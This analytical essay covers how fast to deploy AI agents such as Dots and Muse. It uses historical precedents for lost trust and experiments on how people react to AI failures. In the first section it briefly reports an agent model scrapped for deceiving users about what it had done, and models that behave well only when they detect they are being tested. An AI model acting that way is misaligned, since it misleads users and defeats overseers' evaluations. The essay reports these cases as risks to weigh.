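# Pacing the deployment of AI agents when early failures can permanently damage trust

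## What deciding the pace of deployment involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts, without a person approving every step. Suppose a company has built one that can send email and spend money on a customer's behalf. The agent did well in testing, but nobody knows how it will behave across a million inboxes. The company could release it to everyone now, release it to a few thousand customers and watch what happens, or test it for another year. Deciding the pace of deployment means choosing among such options when one failure in the first months, such as a drained account or a private email sent to the wrong list, might permanently damage trust in the company.

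Companies faced versions of this choice in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent "Built for Everyone" on 8 September. OpenAI started with a smaller group of users for Dots, assistants that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month, then opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December. In between, OpenAI tested Dots on the cheaper plan, as *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported on 20 November. OpenAI also scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

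Dots is an imperfect example of caution. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons for starting small: the product uses a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people actually use it. Only the second reason relates to learning about risk, and only loosely.

Many people have already signed up for AI agents. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. Some weeks after launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

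### Agents, pace and stages

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the 30 products it catalogues. Each had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own. It also had to be able to change things in the world and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to copy and send does not meet this definition, and neither does a script that pays the same bill every month.

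The pace of deployment is how quickly four things grow: the agent's users, its permissions, the stakes of its tasks and the time it works unsupervised. A company can increase one without the others, but it often increases several at once. OpenAI's December step brought in many more potential users, and Ortiz reports that Dots became able to sign in to websites through a password manager the same day. If failures rise after a step like that, it will be hard to tell whether the new users or the new permission caused the increase. A company can still keep supervision tight during such a step. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices a lower price on a television the user recently bought, and starts a refund request only after the user approves.

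Unsupervised time is the least obvious of the four. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the designer's choice. Its five levels range from a user who directs everything to one who only observes. But some of the growth in unsupervised time happens after the designer has finished. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that experienced users were handing over more ambitious work.

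In a staged rollout, a company releases an agent in steps and widens access only after judging the evidence from the previous step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends first replaying known failures offline, then running simulations, then having friendly testers attack the agent in a sealed environment. Next comes a "shadow" period in which the agent reads real data but cannot act on it. The agent then receives a small share of live traffic, with a quick way to withdraw it. The company must set in advance a rule, called a stage gate, for what evidence allows the next step and what evidence stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the range of its capabilities, with provision for retracting an agent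 as well as releasing it. Selling to richer subscribers first is a staged rollout in this sense only if poor results in the autumn would have stopped the December expansion.

### Exposure and what a clean record is worth

Three months without an incident means little unless we know how much the agent did in that time. Exposure is the number of tasks, hours or miles in which a failure could have occurred. Account totals, like the one for Muse, are a poor measure of exposure because they include idle accounts.

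A small invented example shows how exposure should change a belief. Say the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a serious hidden fault, one that would surface in about one task in 10,000. That 10% is the prior probability, the belief held before the new evidence. The company then runs a trial of 10,000 tasks and sees no failure. A sound agent would always produce that result. A faulty one would produce it about 37% of the time, by luck. The posterior probability, the belief after the evidence, is therefore

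(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

The trial lowers the probability that the agent is faulty from 10% to about 4%. If the company had tried only 1,000 tasks, a faulty agent would have passed about 90% of the time and the probability of a fault would still be around 9%, so a short clean trial gives little evidence that a rare fault is absent.

The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If a faulty agent behaves well whenever it is tested, the posterior stays at 10% however long the trial runs.

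### Option value and lasting trust loss

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), a venture investor, applies the idea to firms adopting AI, drawing on older work in economics about investments that a firm cannot undo. A firm that waits and then learns bad news can decline to go ahead and has lost only time, whereas a firm that has committed has already spent the money. Tewari treats a pilot as a third choice, which costs money and earns little but builds knowledge while leaving the later decision open.

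In that model, the most a pilot can lose is what it cost to run. That assumption seems less safe for an agent with access to people's money. A pilot with 500 users can still produce a story that reaches the general public and removes much of the value of the option the pilot was meant to protect.

Later value, V, is the discounted value of full deployment after the first period if trust is intact. Lasting trust loss, L, is the share of V that a public failure permanently destroys, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (nothing left). If the chance of such a failure in the first period is p, the expected loss is p × L × V. With a 5% chance of failure and an L of 0.4, the company loses 2% of later value on average. L excludes temporary damage, so if customers stay away for two years and then return, L is zero, though the delay may be expensive.

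### What "permanent damage" can mean

People who warn of permanent damage may have quite different outcomes in mind, and the size of L depends on which.

In the mildest case, users abandon one product and switch to a rival's agent or go back to booking their own flights. This can put the company out of business, so L is close to 1 for the company, but it may be near zero for everyone else because other companies still offer the service.

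One AI agent's failure can cause a wider loss if the public blames all AI agents for it and rejects the whole category. Through this category-wide blame, careless developers' failures also harm careful developers. A developer that weighs only its own losses will ignore most of this damage, so it will tend to release sooner than its competitors or the public would want.

Law and investment can also close the field. A legislature might forbid agents to make payments, or lenders and investors might stop funding the companies that build them. Either could happen without users turning against the product. A later change of heart among users would not be enough to reopen the field, because a ban stays in force until someone repeals it and engineering teams disperse once the money stops.

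Evidence about one of these outcomes is a poor guide to the others. Someone who cancels Dots after an unwanted purchase may sign up for Muse the same evening, so a company could have many cancellations while people still trust agents in general. Users can also be happy with an agent that a regulator is about to prohibit.

### Who sets the pace

The developer has the most control because it decides who gets the agent and what the agent can access. It also has the clearest reason to hurry. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so revenue grows with every purchase people delegate to it. But a think-tank analysis, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes developers as caught between competitive pressure to deploy and the damage to their reputation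 if their systems cause harm.

Organisations that use an agent, such as banks and retailers, make their own decisions about whether to give it to staff and whether to let customers deal with it. They want to save labour and will have to handle the complaints if the agent fails, but they often have little evidence to guide them. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building business agents commonly leave safeguards to the customer, who cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Of the 30 products in their index, 25 had disclosed no internal safety results by the end of 2025. Defaults also affect the pace, because an organisation can deploy an agent without its administrator doing anything. Ortiz reports that businesses can try Dots at no extra cost until 13 January, when OpenAI will turn them on by default.

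Regulators are accountable for harm to people who never chose to use an agent, and they earn nothing from a successful launch. They can delay deployment directly, as when Dots reached Europe later than the US because regulatory approvals took extra time. But they have an information problem, which One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises as a choice between acting before the evidence is complete and waiting for evidence that often arrives only after wide adoption.

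Users also set the pace in a small way, because they can let an agent do more unsupervised work even if its developer changes nothing. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

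### The argument for starting slowly

The basic case for a slow start has two premises. The first is that failures are most likely early, when designers have seen little real use and users have not learned what to avoid. The second is that trust falls faster than it rises, so it takes more than one success to make up for an early failure. If both are true, the company should limit the agent's deployment while failures are most likely, fix what goes wrong, and expand once failures become less likely.

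The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The nearest support comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how limited internal use of a model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and later restored it with stronger safeguards. This is one company's account of one model, and it does not measure whether failures become rarer with time. Failures could instead rise when an agent such as Dots reaches the general public, months after the supposedly dangerous period. OpenAI calls the subscribers who had Dots first its "power user audience", and such people probably write clearer instructions and notice mistakes sooner than later users.

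In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that distrust is central to public conflicts over risk and that powerful technological and social changes systematically destroy trust. Later researchers tested the asymmetry principle, the claim that bad news lowers trust much more than good news raises it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, with evidence that people's initial trust matters as well as whether the news is good or bad. A new kind of agent has little established trust to protect it after a failure, which favours caution. But if established trust does protect a technology, there is also a case for giving many people good experiences soon, before the first scandal. The agent incidents of 2026 make the risk of losing trust a practical concern.

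The two premises leave out a further assumption, which is that going slowly removes failures rather than merely postponing them. A company that spends a year with a thousand users and fixes nothing will meet the same faults later, when more people will see them.

### The argument against

A slow release forgoes benefits, and those losses are easy to overlook because they never make the news. Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If that pattern is general, caution withholds real benefits. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, because Anthropic sells the agent and the evidence comes almost entirely from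 programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works.

The other objection is that slow deployment keeps faults hidden. Anthropic says that many of its findings could not have come from testing before release, because what an agent does in practice depends on the user and the product as well as the model. A year of laboratory testing would not have shown how people's approval habits change over hundreds of sessions. Those who favour speed can also argue that most mistakes can be undone. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and any one of them could do lasting damage to trust.

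A small release answers part of this objection, since a few thousand real users will expose faults that no laboratory would. The number of faults they find depends on how many tasks they give the agent. Three thousand users who each give it ten tasks a day need about eleven months to reach ten million tasks, while ten million users who each give it one task a day get there in a day. A fault that occurs once in ten million tasks could therefore stay hidden through most of a year-long pilot, then appear almost as soon as the company opens the agent to everyone.

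## How long trust stayed lost after earlier technologies failed

Nobody can yet measure L for AI agents, because their public failures are too recent to show which losses of trust will last. Evidence from nuclear power, vaccines, gene therapy and jet aircraft can serve as a substitute, because all four had conspicuous failures long enough ago to show how much trust returned.

### From a precedent to a number

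Estimating L means comparing a technology's long-run value after a failure with the value it would have had without one. Nobody can observe the second value, so the estimate needs the trend before the failure as well as the figures before and after it. If the technology was already in decline, comparing only the before and after figures would count losses that were coming anyway as effects of the failure.

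It also needs a sensible measure, because users' beliefs, the law and investment recover at different speeds.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It leaked a little radiation and killed no one. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout over more than twenty countries.

American support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 but partly recovered within months. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls from the time, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, shrank again when an official commission published its findings in October, and was 12 points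 by January 1980.

Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 1976, 60% in April 1979, after Three Mile Island, and 73% in June 1986, after Chernobyl. The two accidents don't account for the whole rise. A Harris poll had already found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, and a survey soon after that accident found almost the same level of opposition.

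The most ambitious estimate of the lasting damage comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft. They counted the operating reactors in 34 countries each year and compared growth before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors.

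About 441 reactors operate today. If the other 389 would have existed without Chernobyl, the accident prevented 389 ÷ (441 + 389), or 47%, of the reactors the world would otherwise have, which gives a rough L of 0.47. This figure is very uncertain. The statistical margin of error alone runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, and adjusting the calculation for national income raises L to 0.67.

The larger problem is that reactors take years to build, so the number that start operating in a given year reflects orders placed long before. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and later cancelled every order they had made after 1973. The American fleet was therefore bound to stop growing around the late 1980s, with or without Chernobyl. Yet Makarin and colleagues extrapolate the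 earlier trend and attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. Removing those 173 from the total would lower the rough L to about a third, and removing the missing reactors of other countries where orders had stopped early would lower it further.

The American nuclear industry was well into its decline by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before it. In their earlier article, they list the industry's other problems. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil shocks, leaving utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates approached 20% just as the industry was borrowing for some of the most expensive projects in the country. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without an accident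 of their own.

Chernobyl did affect nuclear power in Italy, where a 1987 referendum led the country to phase out its existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). For Italian nuclear power, L was close to 1 for a generation. Makarin and colleagues also present evidence that competitors turned public fear into policy. Before the accident, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were less likely to, mostly in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by a mining union began to make many more speeches against nuclear power, while members backed by other unions did not. The American result is only a correlation, since companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. The British result is harder to explain in other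 ways, because the same members showed no new interest in hospitals or clean air.

The draft also estimates that each lost reactor would have saved about 816,000 years of life by replacing fuels that pollute the air, so all 389 would have saved 318 million. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking that total literally, because their pollution data start in 2001 and the estimate of 389 lost reactors is itself uncertain. A less speculative finding is that reactors in democracies became nearly four years older on average, relative to those elsewhere, because utilities kept old plants running when they could not build new ones. Older reactors have more accidents, so fear of nuclear power probably made the remaining plants somewhat more dangerous.

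### How support for nuclear power returned

Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argued in 2001 that American opposition had hardened after Chernobyl and barely changed since. In a March 1999 poll, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Gallup found more support when it asked about using nuclear energy. Its *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57% of Americans were in favour in 1994, eight years after the accident. Support reached 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and was back to 61% in 2025.

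American support for nuclear power seems to depend partly on how badly people need it, rather than recovering steadily after an accident. In an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, support was 45% in 1999, ten points lower than in 1989, so Americans were more favourable three years after Chernobyl than thirteen years after it. The 2016 low came five years after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and Gallup attributed it less to worry about accidents than to cheap oil and gas.

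The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77% of respondents favoured nuclear energy in May 2026, a record, up from about half in 1983. Bisconti has worked for the nuclear industry and the survey offered no "don't know" option, so the figure may overstate support, but Gallup's polling shows a trend in the same direction. Gallup (2026) found that 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in March 2026, down from 63% in 2001. Investment is following. *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that owners are trying to revive three closed American plants, partly to meet demand from data centres. One is on Three Mile Island and may reopen in 2027, 48 years after the accident at the neighbouring reactor.

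### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when Sanofi announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. The government suspended the programme, politicians took up the story, and parents began to refuse other vaccines too.

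In 2015, the Philippines was among the ten countries most confident in vaccines. Heidi Larson, an anthropologist who studies vaccine confidence, and her colleagues surveyed Filipinos that year and again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%. Many people who no longer strongly agreed may still have vaccinated their children, but *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, describes a sharp fall in vaccination rates, followed by outbreaks of measles and polio.

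This is an unusually clear case of people blaming a whole category of products for a problem with one of them. Sanofi's warning concerned one vaccine and one group of recipients, and it had no bearing on whether the measles vaccine worked.

*Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which estimated confidence in 149 countries between 2015 and 2019, found that confidence in the Philippines began to recover fairly soon after its 2018 low, though it did not return to its 2015 level. COVID-19 then brought a long lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate, so it is impossible to know how long the recovery would have taken otherwise. In *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*, Philippine policymakers who lived through the recovery called it "endless". Dengvaxia itself left the Philippine market, so there was no recovery to measure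 for that product.

The health department gave the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of children before Sanofi's longer-term analysis was available. A smaller first stage would have exposed fewer families to the risk and left fewer parents looking for signs of harm.

### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by delivering a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, joined a gene therapy trial. He died four days after receiving the treatment, when the virus set off an extreme immune reaction. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys in earlier animal tests had already developed similar, fatal liver damage.

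In trials for a severe immune disorder, gene therapy cured children but gave several of them leukaemia, because the new gene had landed beside a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the FDA eased the halt that April, after an advisory committee met to discuss safeguards.

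Reviews disagree about how much damage this did. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says development basically halted until a recent renaissance, whereas *Gene therapy* says it slowed. The first European approval came in 2012, thirteen years after Gelsinger's death. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* dates the first American approvals to between August and December 2017. They were for two cancer treatments that alter a patient's immune cells outside the body, and for Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness.

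Those eighteen years include time the science needed anyway, so they don't show how long trust took to recover. The first trial began in 1990, and nine years later the field still had no successful product. Researchers also needed safer viruses. Luxturna uses one that causes no known human disease and rarely inserts itself into a patient's DNA, according to *Gene therapy for ultrarare diseases*. Fear among regulators and investors probably caused some of the delay too, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the ordinary slowness of difficult science.

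The recovery now looks complete. Regulators approved several more treatments between 2019 and 2021, including one for spinal muscular atrophy.

### Two recoveries

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which used killed virus. Within weeks, some vaccinated children became paralysed. Cutter Laboratories had released several batches containing live virus. About 120,000 children received those batches, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Two hundred were left with lasting disabilities and ten died.

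The Cutter incident of 1955 injured more people than Three Mile Island, and the product was far more clearly at fault than in the Dengvaxia affair. The government suspended polio vaccination for safety checks in May and restarted it within weeks. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957, and this decline strengthened public acceptance of vaccines in general. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* notes that doctors kept using the killed vaccine widely until a live one, licensed in 1961, replaced it. The live vaccine was cheaper and easier to give.

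Cutter never made polio vaccine again. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book on the case, describes lasting consequences for product liability and the health of the vaccine industry. Parents' trust came back quickly, but manufacturers still faced the legal risk half a century later.

Jet travel recovered in a similar way. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air near Italy, killing everyone on board, and the fleet stopped flying. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate repeated flights until the metal tore. The cause was fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress, and engineers could design against it.

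A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958. Boeing's 707 followed within weeks and passengers filled it, so the public had not turned against jets. De Havilland, however, never regained its lead, and another British manufacturer took over the company in 1960. The crashes certainly lost de Havilland a four-year head start, but distrust of the Comet only partly explains the company's decline, because the 707 was also larger and cheaper to run per passenger.

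### How permanent the losses were

The table separates the technology as a whole from the product or maker that failed.

| Failure | Technology as a whole | Product or maker |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nearly half of the lost lead in polls returned in nine months; orders were already collapsing | The damaged reactor never ran again |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Decades, and longest where voters chose a ban | Other reactors of the same design kept running after upgrades |
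| Dengvaxia, 2017 | Partial recovery in about two years, then the pandemic | Left the Philippine market |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | Thirteen years to a European approval, eighteen to an American one | Later products used safer viruses |
| Cutter's polio vaccine, 1955 | Weeks to months | Cutter stopped making it |
| Comet, 1954 | Four years | De Havilland never regained its lead |

These cases suggest that a failure usually doesn't permanently damage trust in a technology, though it often does for the product that failed. Driverless cars later followed the same pattern, when Uber and Cruise ended their programs after accidents while Waymo expanded. Even nuclear power, the standard example of lasting public rejection, has near-record support in the United States.

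A loss that ends can still be ruinous. Suppose a failure delays all later deployment by T years, and a company discounts future income at a rate r. The share of V that the delay costs is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T.

At a discount rate of 10%, a three-month halt reduces the present value of later benefits by about 2%, a four-year gap by 32% and an eighteen-year gap by 82%. L is zero in all three cases because everything eventually comes back, but a company facing the eighteen-year gap should plan as though L were 0.82. For a government that discounts at 2%, the same gap would reduce present value by 30%. Some of the disagreement about whether trust is "permanently" lost may reflect differences in how long people are prepared to wait.

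The amount of harm doesn't explain well which losses of trust lasted. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children, but the public trusted polio vaccination again within months, while people still talk about Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. Whether people had an alternative seems to matter more. Parents in 1955 had no other protection against a disease they saw every summer. Americans who disliked nuclear power had coal, and in polls after Three Mile Island, large majorities preferred coal or solar power when given the choice.

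A credible fix helped when it came quickly and was easy to understand, such as withdrawing one firm's batches or redesigning a cabin, but it was not always enough. Upgrading every reactor of the Chernobyl type did little to restore trust in nuclear power in Italy. The problem with Dengvaxia was harder to fix because the danger depended on a child's medical history, which many parents did not know. The harm could also take years to appear, so any later illness could seem to be caused by the vaccine.

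Concealment is usually the first explanation people give, but the evidence for it is mixed. Soviet officials had hidden a flaw in the design of Chernobyl's reactor from its operators, and the government then hid the accident for two days (GZERO Media, 2026). That surely made matters worse. But most Americans also believed that the utility at Three Mile Island had hidden the danger, and support for nuclear power still recovered considerably within months. The Dengvaxia scare began with a disclosure by the manufacturer. Openness therefore does not guarantee a low L, though it may be right for other reasons.

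The form of the legal response had a clearer effect on how long recovery took. The FDA's 2003 halt covered only gene therapy trials that used one type of virus in one type of cell, and the agency could lift it once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Italy's ban on nuclear power covered the whole industry and set no conditions for lifting it.

### The recoveries that nobody wrote about

These six failures are a biased sample, because they are all famous. Writers often return to collapses but seldom describe products that recovered quickly. Suppose 100 technologies have a serious public failure, and 90 recover within a year while 10 collapse. If historians write about eight of the collapses and nine of the recoveries, a reader will find 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of such failures end in collapse, when the true share is one in ten.

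The bias can also run the other way, because some technologies may have failed so early that no one recorded their history, and gene therapy is well known partly because it recovered. The first bias is probably stronger for something as widely used as AI agents, so an L taken from famous disasters should be lowered somewhat, though by how much is a matter of judgement. Experiments on how people respond to AI errors can supply some of the missing evidence, but only over short periods.

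All six failures also involved bodily harm or the fear of it. An agent that empties a bank account causes a different kind of fear, and we can't tell from these cases how long that fear lasts.

### A checklist for estimating L

1. Estimate L twice, once for the product and once for AI agents in general. Precedent suggests a high value for the product and a much lower one for the category.
2. Look at the trend before the failure. If customers or investors were already leaving, count only the additional loss.
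3. Ask what people would use instead. L is higher when the substitute is easy, and many people can go back to booking their own flights tomorrow. It is lower for users who have no other help.
4. Ask whether the developer could show the cause and the repair within weeks. A faulty permission setting is easier to explain than a model that occasionally deceives its users.
5. Ask whether the harm would have a clear end. The bank can reverse a wrong payment, but a leaked medical file may worry its owner for years, much as Dengvaxia worried parents.
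6. Find out who would gain from keeping the failure in the news. Competitors with political connections raise L.
7. Consider the likeliest legal response. A halt that ends when the developer meets stated conditions keeps L low, and a ban that only a new vote can lift pushes it towards 1.
8. Check whether anyone knew about the fault and kept quiet. Treat this as a reason to raise L, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests.

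## How people respond when AI systems and agents fail

Earlier technologies usually recovered from a public failure, even when the product that failed did not. Two kinds of evidence help show whether AI agents will do the same. The first is well-controlled but short experiments in which people watch or imagine an AI system failing and then say how much they still trust it. The second is polls of Americans about AI, taken after real incidents involving AI agents in 2026, though these have no comparison group.

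### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could tie their pay to forecasts from an algorithm or from a person. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had seen no forecasts. This held even when they had seen the algorithm forecast more accurately than the person.

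*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung) summarises research showing that people are indifferent between an algorithm and a human adviser when they don't know how well either performs. After both give bad advice, people's reliance on the algorithm falls more than their reliance on the human. If AI agents resemble these algorithms, people initially trust a new agent about as much as a human assistant, but lose more trust in it after the same mistake.

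Later results suggest the effect is less general than it first seemed. In experiments by Berger and colleagues in 2021, which Longoni and her co-authors also describe, the extra loss of reliance did not occur when the algorithm could learn. It is unclear whether AI agents would benefit from this. Developers improve them, but a customer whose agent makes the same booking error twice in a week has little reason to think it is improving.

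People can also get used to imperfect systems. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reviews several studies in which trust grew despite continuing errors. In one, people trusted a robot more after several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another, logistics workers came to trust an AI planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. Dietvorst's participants had no chance to learn this way, because they saw the errors and then had to choose. Some of the aversion may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the errors and fade if people keep using the system.

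Other experiments found that people judge algorithms more leniently than they judge humans. According to Longoni and colleagues, people respond less negatively to a company's harmful mistake when an algorithm caused it, and feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because someone can think that nobody behaved wickedly and still refuse to give the agent access to a bank account, and it is the refusal that raises L.

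### First failures and early failures

Tabatabaei and colleagues asked 54 people, mostly students and university staff, to solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The first puzzle went smoothly. In the second, fourth and sixth, the researchers had the robot freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or close its gripper on nothing. Participants rated their trust after the first puzzle and after each failure.

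Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. Ratings after the second and third failures did not differ significantly. This does not show that the number of failures is unimportant, because the test compared only two failures with three and left out the drop after the first. The starting score was close to the maximum, so trust had much more room to fall than to rise.

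The more severe failures, the misplaced piece and the failed grip, damaged trust more than the freeze did. A severe failure also did more damage when it followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, trust was higher when the robot explained the error and fixed it than when it carried on in silence. A vaguer apology that left the repair to the participant worked about as well. Announcing the freeze made no reliable difference to trust.

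If the same holds for agents, a customer who learns of a wrong payment from the agent itself will lose less trust than one who finds it on a bank statement. But the experiment was very different from a wrong payment. Nothing in it could hurt anyone, the researchers had warned participants that the robot might make minor errors, and participants rated the robot but never decided whether to keep using it.

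Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Nesset and colleagues, who found that trust falls most sharply after the first failure and that later ones matter less. The case for a slow start depends on early failures being worse than late ones. This finding doesn't show that, because a company that delays its first public failure from the second month to the twentieth will still have a first failure. To learn whether timing matters, researchers would have to expose people to the same failure at different points and compare the results. The robot experiment could not do this because the first failure always came in the second puzzle.

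Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, varied the timing of failures, but the subjects were AI models, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. Four agents played a series of puzzle games together. Three were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a script that gave wrong answers when Chen chose. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin, while relying on a wrong answer could eliminate a player, so an agent that stopped checking was in effect trusting its teammate. With a reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%.

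The effect of a good early record varied by model. Chen compared two failures near the start with two failures after three reliable games, measuring the share of checks in the last three games that targeted the teammate that had failed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 55% after early failures and 39% after later ones, so the good start may have provided some protection. For GPT-5.1, the share was higher after later failures (92%) than after early ones (82%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. People might also react either way, since a long clean record could lead customers to treat a failure as a fluke or to feel betrayed by it.

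Chen also found that two failures in a row left more suspicion than two failures far apart. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57% of checks targeted the unreliable teammate when the failures were consecutive and 24% when they were far apart. Nobody has shown that people react this way to AI companies. If they do, bad news concentrated in one month would reduce trust more than the same news spread over a year.

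### Blaming the whole category

Longoni and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence of category-wide blame. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, they compared reactions to failures by algorithms and by people doing government work, such as allocating disability benefits or detecting fraud. News of one algorithm's failure changed what participants expected of a different algorithm more than news of one official's failure changed what they expected of a different official.

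The researchers' explanation is that people see AI systems as all alike. In a preliminary study, they asked 300 people how much various officials and algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves. The average rating was 5.34 out of 7 for the humans and 1.86 for the algorithms, a very large difference of 1.7 standard deviations. People tend to see members of other groups as more similar to one another than they are, so they may treat one bad algorithm as evidence about the rest. The difference in ratings measures how foreign algorithms seem, not how much blame spreads between them. Further studies supported the explanation by measuring how similar people thought AI systems were and by drawing attention to the differences between them.

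Longoni and colleagues note that government algorithms come from many suppliers and probably differ considerably. Judging other systems by one system's failure is more reasonable with AI agents, because many products run on the same few models. If a model takes actions its user never authorised, customers of every product built on it have reason to worry. Some blame of AI agents in general is therefore an ordinary response to evidence, and a company can't expect to remove it by pointing out that its agent is sold under a different name.

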